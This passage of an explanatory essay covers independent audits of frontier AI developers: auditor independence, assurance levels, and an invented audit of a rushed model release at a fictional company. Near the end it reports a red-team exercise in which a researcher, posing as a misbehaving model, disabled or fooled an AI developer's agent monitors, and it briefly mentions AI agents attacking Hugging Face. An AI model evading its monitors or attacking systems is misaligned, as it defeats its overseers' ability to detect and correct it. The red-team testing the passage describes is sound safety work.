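The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on December 31, receive the report in 2029 and still have kept its promise. None of the dated commitments requires the company to publish the report. The last commitment is weaker than the others, because the companies promise only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

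The deadlines also require a company to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards for the auditor to apply, and before its board committee has to meet. Executives may therefore choose the auditor and agree the scope of work themselves. A company could avoid this by having the committee approve both, which the accord doesn't prevent.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between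 developers would reduce the risks.

The Gujarat results partly support Pascal, since the plants that cut their pollution were those with the most to fear from the regulator. But an honest audit could have some effect even if the accord includes no penalty. A company would find it hard to claim good faith under California's ban on false statements about its framework if its own auditor had told it in writing that the controls did not work. This risk also gives executives a reason to prefer an auditor who words criticism mildly.

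Auditors may find many problems that they have reason to understate. The day the companies signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed that executives had called for faster model testing, and the testing then went ahead without appropriate security checks. An auditor who found such emails would have to describe them in a report to the company that pays the auditor's fee.

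Critics have also objected that the accord leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. The same firm might help a developer design its controls and then review them favourably. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and she recommends minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Both would probably bring her firm business. Her criticism is still sound, and anyone can check it against the two-page accord. She also calls for disclosure of conflicts and outside checks on quality, but not for a change in who pays for audits.

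### How to make the auditor less dependent

| Remedy | Evidence from other industries | Main difficulty with AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from a common pool | Part of the Gujarat package; auditors report fewer violations when the supplier pays | Somebody has to run the pool and set fees |
| Assignment by a third party | Part of the Gujarat package | Few firms to choose from |
| Rotation | Returning auditors report fewer violations; Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports | New auditors need time to learn the company |
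| Cooling-off periods | Neither study tested them | Many people with the right knowledge recently worked for a developer |
| A body that inspects auditors | Back-checks were part of the Gujarat package | It needs access to the same secrets as the auditor |

The Illinois rules on fees and financial interests address the most obvious conflicts of interest. But the developer still chooses the auditor each year, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the developer. The small size of the market makes this worse, because an audit firm with six clients paying equal fees loses a sixth of its income when one leaves.

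A pool would weaken that link. If each audit cost $10 million, the six signatories would together pay $60 million a year, which is little for companies of this size. The size of the fee matters as much as its source. In Gujarat, the usual audit fee was less than the measurements cost, and a regulator could have discovered this by comparing the two. A board committee can check the fee for an AI audit in the same way, by asking how many hours it covers and how many records the auditors have to read in that time.

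Pooled payment is less effective if the developer can still pick the most lenient firm. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to solving this because it can commission independent evaluations itself. The United States has no equivalent for AI audits. The accord's signatories could ask an outside body to assign their auditors without waiting for Congress.

Duflo and colleagues suggest rotating auditors only after more than a year when they need time to learn a client's books, as they surely would at a company that trains frontier models. The supply-chain result concerns individual auditors who return to a factory, so an audit firm could replace the people on its team every two or three years and keep its files and its understanding of the company. This would keep individual auditors from becoming too familiar with the company, but the firm would still want its contract renewed.

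A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. American law, for example, bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year. A similar rule for AI evaluators would need to cover moves in both directions, because an evaluator who hopes to join a developer has much the same reason to soften criticism of it as one who recently worked there.

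After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress put the auditors of listed companies under a non-profit body that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also asked for compulsory rotation of auditors, without success. An inspecting body for AI could copy the Gujarat back-checks by having a second team redo a random fifth of each auditor's work. If an auditor had skipped ten checks and reported them as done, the second team would have an 89% chance of redoing at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

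Back-checks work better for factual findings than for judgements. A second team can establish whether a company tested the model it released, because the records, unlike smoke from a chimney, won't have changed since the first visit. But two honest teams could disagree about whether executives weighed the results properly before a launch. Inspectors should therefore treat a factual error in the first team's report, such as a wrong date, much more seriously than a difference in judgement. They should also check whether one audit firm's judgements always favour its clients.

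If the whole Gujarat package isn't feasible, back-checks by a body that can bar an auditor from working for any of the companies look like the most promising part to try first. The developer would still hire its own auditor, but an auditor who was lenient to please one client would risk losing all of them. Nobody has tested back-checks and the threat of a bar without the rest of the package, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

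### When too few people can do the work

The strictest rules could leave nobody to do the audits. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, and more offered to take part than it needed. Far fewer evaluators have the skill to judge a frontier AI model, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to keep a developer's cooperation, as METR has acknowledged about itself.

Suppose eight firms are able to audit a particular developer. Three have advised it on its safeguards, two employ people who left it in the past two years, and one has received research funding from it. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude these six and leave two. If each remaining firm may serve for three years and must then stay away for six, the developer runs out of auditors after six years, and random assignment has at most two firms to draw from. The excluded firms may also be the ones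 most likely to notice that a test was too easy.

This is a strong argument against applying every rule at once in 2027, but it is weaker for the parts of an audit that don't require knowledge of how models work. Those parts involve checking dates, tracing sign-offs, comparing drafts and asking why a meeting has no minutes, which accountants and investigators already do in other industries. The supply-chain research suggests that training in auditing helps more than academic credentials. Desai also separates technical evaluators from assurance professionals and thinks neither background qualifies someone for the whole job.

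A developer could therefore hire a strictly independent firm to check its records and lead the audit, and let technical specialists work under looser independence rules. The specialists would disclose their past employers, shares and research funding, and the lead auditor would decide what goes into the report. If every available specialist had a conflict of interest, the report could say so and claim a lower assurance level for that part of the audit.

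Cooling-off rules could also be limited to a person's former employer, so that a researcher who left OpenAI last year could work on an audit of Google. This would considerably enlarge the pool of eligible auditors. But if the researcher still owned OpenAI shares, a harsh report on Google might make them money, so the rule would also need to cover shares in the audited company's rivals.

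## A worked audit of a rushed release

An auditor who claims a lower assurance level for part of a report needs a scale that readers understand. Brundage and colleagues propose one with four levels and give rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor does | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; asks key staff who reports to whom | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
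| 2, moderate | Months; samples of test logs, decision records, details of past incidents | Repeats some of the company's own tests; interviews staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; deliberate deception | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; every model and process, and internal messages about safety | Reviews major decisions as executives make them | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
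| 4, very high | Continuous; logs that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice | Several separate teams verify hardware and records | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

When the scale was published in January 2026, level 1 was the highest anyone had achieved. Its creators counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits to reach it. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which they expected to be practical by the middle of 2026. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible at the time, but thought that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

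An audit of a rushed launch needs at least level 2. At level 1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, and a company that rushed a launch will usually say it followed its process.

### Yearly reviews, release reviews and internal auditors

Brundage and colleagues want the timing of each review to match how fast its subject changes. Culture and governance change slowly, so an auditor would examine them in depth once or twice a year. After a release or a serious incident, the auditor would separately check whether the safeguards worked on that occasion. Software would continuously monitor anything that changes daily, such as how a model behaves for its users.

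A culture review and a release review are more useful together. If the culture review takes place in October, staff describe how the company treats bad test results before anyone knows which launch will go wrong in March, so hindsight can't bias their answers. After the March launch, the auditor can compare those answers with what people did.

A company could also employ its own auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a team that reports to the board and can see the company's records and systems. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would have to cover about three launches at once. For unexpected events, such as a launch without a required sign-off, they suggest a rapid review lasting six to eight weeks, which is too slow to affect a launch ten days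 away.

Internal auditors would be more useful for work that requires being inside the company. They can sit in on the launch meeting, copy messages before the system deletes them, and check six months later whether managers made the fixes they promised. Gomez and colleagues concede that outsiders may think the company is judging itself. Brundage and colleagues agree, and don't accept internal audit alone as independent. One compromise is a chief auditor on the staff who brings in outside specialists for the most sensitive reviews.

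### A launch moves forward by 19 days

In this invented example, an AI developer called Larkfield starts testing a new model on 1 March and plans to test for four weeks before a launch on 31 March. On 4 March a rival releases a strong model. The next day, Larkfield's chief executive moves the launch to 12 March and cuts the test period to ten days.

An outside auditor reviewed Larkfield's culture the previous October. The contract also calls for a review after every major release, so the auditor returns on 12 April for a level 2 audit of the launch.

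The auditor first needs to know which rules applied. Version 2.0 of Larkfield's safety framework was in force on launch day. It gave outside testers at least ten working days unless the company's safety committee approved less in writing. The version on Larkfield's website, 2.1, took effect on 15 March, three days after the launch, and gives testers "adequate time" with each model. The document's editing history shows that somebody began drafting this looser wording on 8 March.

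Neither version mentions a four-week test period, which was only an internal plan. Cutting it therefore broke no promise in itself, though the auditor can use the cut to decide where to look.

The auditor then turns version 2.0 into yes-or-no questions, a method that *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* borrows from finance. For example, Larkfield promised that its head of safety would decide on each release based on the test results. The auditor asks whether the results reached her before she decided, whether she approved the release before the launch, and whether anybody answered written objections. Writing these questions before opening the evidence keeps the auditor from picking questions that make the company look good or bad.

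### Securing the records

On the first morning, the auditor asks Larkfield to switch off automatic deletion. Gomez and colleagues made up a sample finding to show what an audit report might contain, in which a company had purged its incident logs on the normal schedule before anyone could investigate. At Larkfield, the request comes slightly too late to save what staff wrote before the launch about using the new model internally, because they used a chat channel that deletes messages after 30 days.

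Most of the other records survive. The auditor collects the test logs with their start and end times, the launch approvals, every written exception and the deployment system's history. Each test log includes a fingerprint of the model, a short code computed from its files that changes if anybody alters them. If the fingerprint in the log matches the released model's, Larkfield tested the model it released. The auditor also compares the safety filters and settings, because the same model can behave very differently if they change.

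All these times come from Larkfield's own computers, so the auditor checks them against the bill from Larkfield's cloud supplier. The bill shows when the test machines were running, and Larkfield can't edit the supplier's copy.

### Whether anyone could stop the launch

Officially, the head of safety can stop any launch at Larkfield. The auditor asks an engineer to go through a release from start to finish and finds that the release software has only a checkbox for safety approval, which a product manager can tick without having that approval. Larkfield has not broken a promise, because version 2.0 does not require a technical block, but the approval requirement works only if people follow it.

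Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for documented cases in which a framework halted or changed a launch and for launches that went ahead despite unresolved concerns. Larkfield's tests had found serious problems before six earlier releases. The company delayed the first two. Then a new head of product arrived, and the company released the next four on schedule with last-minute fixes.

If Larkfield still delayed half of such launches, the chance of four in a row going out on time would be only about 6% (0.5⁴). That is low enough to investigate, but the later problems may have been easier to fix, so the auditor reviews all four launches before drawing a conclusion.

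### Interviews away from managers

The auditor interviews 24 people: three executives, four managers, all eight people who test for dangerous capabilities, and nine from teams that had little to do with the launch. The last nine can describe the wider company, and including them makes it harder for managers to work out who said what.

Staff may hold back for the same reasons that keep potential whistleblowers quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews* suggests private interviews, so the auditor meets each person alone, with no manager or company lawyer present. The auditor also gets Larkfield to confirm in writing that confidentiality agreements do not apply, and interviews the testers first, before the executives' version of events can circulate.

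The questions start with specific events, such as what happened on 5 March, because the auditor can check the answers. A general question about whether Larkfield takes safety seriously is less useful, since people mostly answer yes.

One manager says the outside testers had the model for "about two weeks", but the access log shows four working days. The auditor uses the log's figure and doesn't treat the mistake as a sign of dishonesty, because the manager was probably thinking of the previous release and has no obvious reason to lie about something so easy to check.

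### Why the auditor checks every release

Larkfield's website lists 14 releases in three years. The deployment system lists 20 because it includes previews for business customers and special versions for partners. The auditor works from the longer list because Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing only a company's most visible product, which may also be its best-behaved.

Checking a random sample would be cheaper. Suppose that 2 of the 20 releases broke a promise and the auditor examines 5 at random. The probability of missing both is

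(18/20) × (17/19) × (16/18) × (15/17) × (14/16) ≈ 0.55.

| Releases examined | Chance of missing both breaches |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 20 | 0% |

The table assumes that the auditor recognises any breach in a release they examine. In practice, the chances of missing both would be somewhat higher.

Sampling works well in accounting because the lists are long. If a tenth of a company's 20,000 payments broke a rule, a random sample of 60 would miss every bad payment less than once in 500 tries. Frontier developers release so few models that an auditor can check the key dates for every one and then study the unusual ones closely. Random sampling is still sensible within a release with thousands of test records.

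Level 2 also depends on the auditor's sample being typical. A launch in a quiet month may be weak evidence about a launch in the week after a rival's.

Larkfield's full list of 20 releases includes two breaches, both cases in which the company finished required tests after the launch. One was the March release. The other was a preview for business customers the year before, which an auditor working from the website would not have seen. Both came within two weeks of a rival's launch, as did only two of the other 18 releases. If the breaches were unrelated to rivals' launches, both would fall among those four releases only about 3% of the time (6 of the 190 possible pairs).

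Together, the two breaches are better evidence of competitive pressure than either is alone, provided the auditor chose the two-week window in advance. An auditor who tried several windows would have a good chance of finding one that fit. Two breaches are still a small sample. The 16 calmer releases add little to the clean-record calculation, because Larkfield probably gave up very little by complying in those cases.

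### Grading the findings

The auditor gives each promise one of four grades. "Conforming" means the company did what it promised. An "approved exception" is a departure that the framework allowed and the right person approved before the launch, with a reason. If the approval came after the launch, the grade is "breach". "No evidence" means the auditor can't tell because records are missing or the evidence conflicts.

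| Promise in version 2.0 | What the auditor found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Test for help with biological weapons before release | Tests on the released version ended on 9 March | Conforming |
| Give outside testers ten working days, unless the safety committee approves less | Four working days; the committee approved this on 8 March | Approved exception |
| Finish tests for help with cyberattacks before release | The last tests ended on 13 March, a day after launch | Breach |
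| Assess the risks before staff use the model internally | Managers say they did; the messages no longer exist | No evidence |
| Let the head of safety decide on the release from the test results | She signed on 11 March; staff disagree about whether the date could still move | No evidence |

If the auditor could record only "pass" or "fail", they would have to choose one for the four days of outside testing. A pass would hide that Larkfield approved one such exception in its first ten releases and six in its last ten. No single exception looks bad, but the company has come to treat these exceptions as normal, and version 2.1 has since made them unnecessary.

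The late tests found nothing alarming, so the breach turned out to be harmless. It is still a breach because nobody at Larkfield knew the results when the company released the model. The auditor reports the results next to the grade so that readers can judge how serious the breach was.

The missing messages are harder to judge. Larkfield had set the deletion schedule two years earlier, so the auditor has no reason to suspect that anyone deliberately destroyed them. If Larkfield still had the messages and refused without good reason to hand them over, the auditor could hold that against it. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, and auditors in other fields already do it.

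The auditor doesn't add up the grades. "One out of five" would give a lost chat channel the same weight as a late test, and "no breach in four out of five" would count both unanswered questions in Larkfield's favour.

### When the documents are clean and the interviews conflict

The paperwork for the launch decision is in good order. The head of safety received the results on the evening of 10 March and opened the file twice, for about two hours in total. The minutes of a meeting the next day record no objections. She signed off that afternoon, and the developer released the model on the morning of 12 March. An auditor with only these documents would grade the promise as conforming.

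All seven executives and managers say that the chief executive could have delayed the launch up to the last moment. Five of the eight testers say that she settled the date on 5 March and that no test result would have changed it. Two thought the date could still change, and one doesn't know. One of the five adds that she told her manager on 9 March that the biological tests had left out the hardest tasks, and that he told her to put them in the plan for the next release. He remembers her raising it as a suggestion for later.

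The auditor confirms from a calendar that the two spoke for 15 minutes on 9 March, but neither wrote anything down. The auditor also confirms from the test log that the biological tests had 150 tasks, compared with 400 for the previous model. Version 2.0 sets no minimum number of tasks, so the grade for those tests stands, with a note about the cut. Larkfield had also booked a customer event for 12 March. That proves little, because companies book events for launches they are still willing to postpone.

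The October review is more useful. Months before the rival's launch, only three of the same eight testers agreed that Larkfield would delay a release over a bad result. The four on-time launches support the same conclusion. But the five testers work together and have surely talked about March, so their accounts aren't independent. None of them attended the meeting on 11 March. No alarming result arrived before the launch, so nobody found out whether the head of safety would have tried to stop it or whether the chief executive would have let her.

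The auditor thinks the testers are probably right that the date was very hard to move. That isn't enough to find that Larkfield broke its promise. The conclusion could read:

Larkfield's head of safety received the test results and approved the release before launch. Five of eight testers said the launch date was already fixed. Managers disputed this, and no result in March tested whether it was true. The evidence leans towards the testers' account, but the auditor could not determine whether the head of safety was free in practice to delay the launch. The auditor worked at a moderate level of assurance and assumed that Larkfield's records are genuine.

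Looser wording would mislead readers. "The auditor found no evidence of pressure" would be false, because the testers' statements are evidence. "Managers forced the launch through" would go beyond what anyone established.

The assurance level describes how much work went into the audit, but the auditor's confidence varies by finding. The auditor is highly confident about the late cyberattack tests, because the logs and the supplier's bill agree, but has little confidence in the finding about the launch decision, which depends on what people remember and on what they would have done.

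Larkfield sees a draft and can correct factual errors. It replies that the testers were not present when the head of safety made her decision. This is true and relevant, so the auditor prints it beside the finding but does not change the grade. The auditor leaves out the conversation of 9 March, because the manager would know at once who had described it and the tester has not agreed to have it published.

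The report also recommends that release software block a launch until the required tests have finished, and that the head of safety write down before testing starts which results would delay the launch. At the next rushed release, an auditor could compare that note with what she did.

### What would void the conclusion

Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. At Larkfield, the findings about the past do not lapse. The cyberattack tests ended after the launch, and a better process next year won't change that. Only evidence that the records were wrong, such as a forged log, would void that finding.

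Conclusions about how Larkfield works now go out of date much faster. The auditor lists the events that would void them:

- Larkfield changes the model, its safety filters or who can use it. The test results then no longer describe what people are using.
- The company replaces its framework, or changes who can approve or stop a release.
- The chief executive, the head of safety or the head of product leaves.
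- Somebody produces messages or testimony about 5 March that the auditor has not seen.
- Twelve months pass without a new culture review.

The hard part is deciding how big a change must be to void the conclusion. If every small adjustment to a filter counted, the conclusion would be void within days, but if only a new model counted, Larkfield could switch off half its filters and still advertise the audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on a threshold for AI. The auditor could set one for Larkfield, for example by repeating a small set of tests after each change and voiding the conclusion if the results get worse by more than a stated amount.

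### Which steps outsiders have carried out

Auditors and evaluators have already done parts of such an audit at real companies, mostly to assess how dangerous the models are. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic supplied written answers, interviews and a completed checklist for METR's review of the company's pilot sabotage report. METR went further in its pilot at four companies by examining unreleased models, and it tentatively planned a similar round for late 2026.

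A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort and found several new vulnerabilities. METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

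| Step in the Larkfield audit | Where it stands at real AI companies |
|---|---|
| Test unreleased models with access to non-public information | METR has done this at four companies |
| Interview staff about a company's claims | METR has done this at Anthropic, on sabotage risk |
| Test safeguards from inside the company | METR has done this at Anthropic, on part of its monitoring |
| Repeat a company-wide review on a schedule | METR has completed one round and planned another |
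| Check every release against the framework in force and grade each promise | Proposal |
| Compare private interviews at several ranks with launch records | Proposal; experts did similar work at Boeing |
| Void conclusions automatically when conditions change | Proposal; information security and aviation have versions of it |

None of the METR assessments in the table was meant to establish whether a company had kept its promises on a particular launch. Anthropic and G42 had promised outside reviews of that kind, but in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks had covered compliance with safety frameworks.

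AVERI, the non-profit that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 to promote such audits, does not intend to become a regular auditor, but Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it has plans for pilot audits. Six companies have also promised to engage auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could also try the missing steps if their contracts give them the launch records and let them talk to staff in private.
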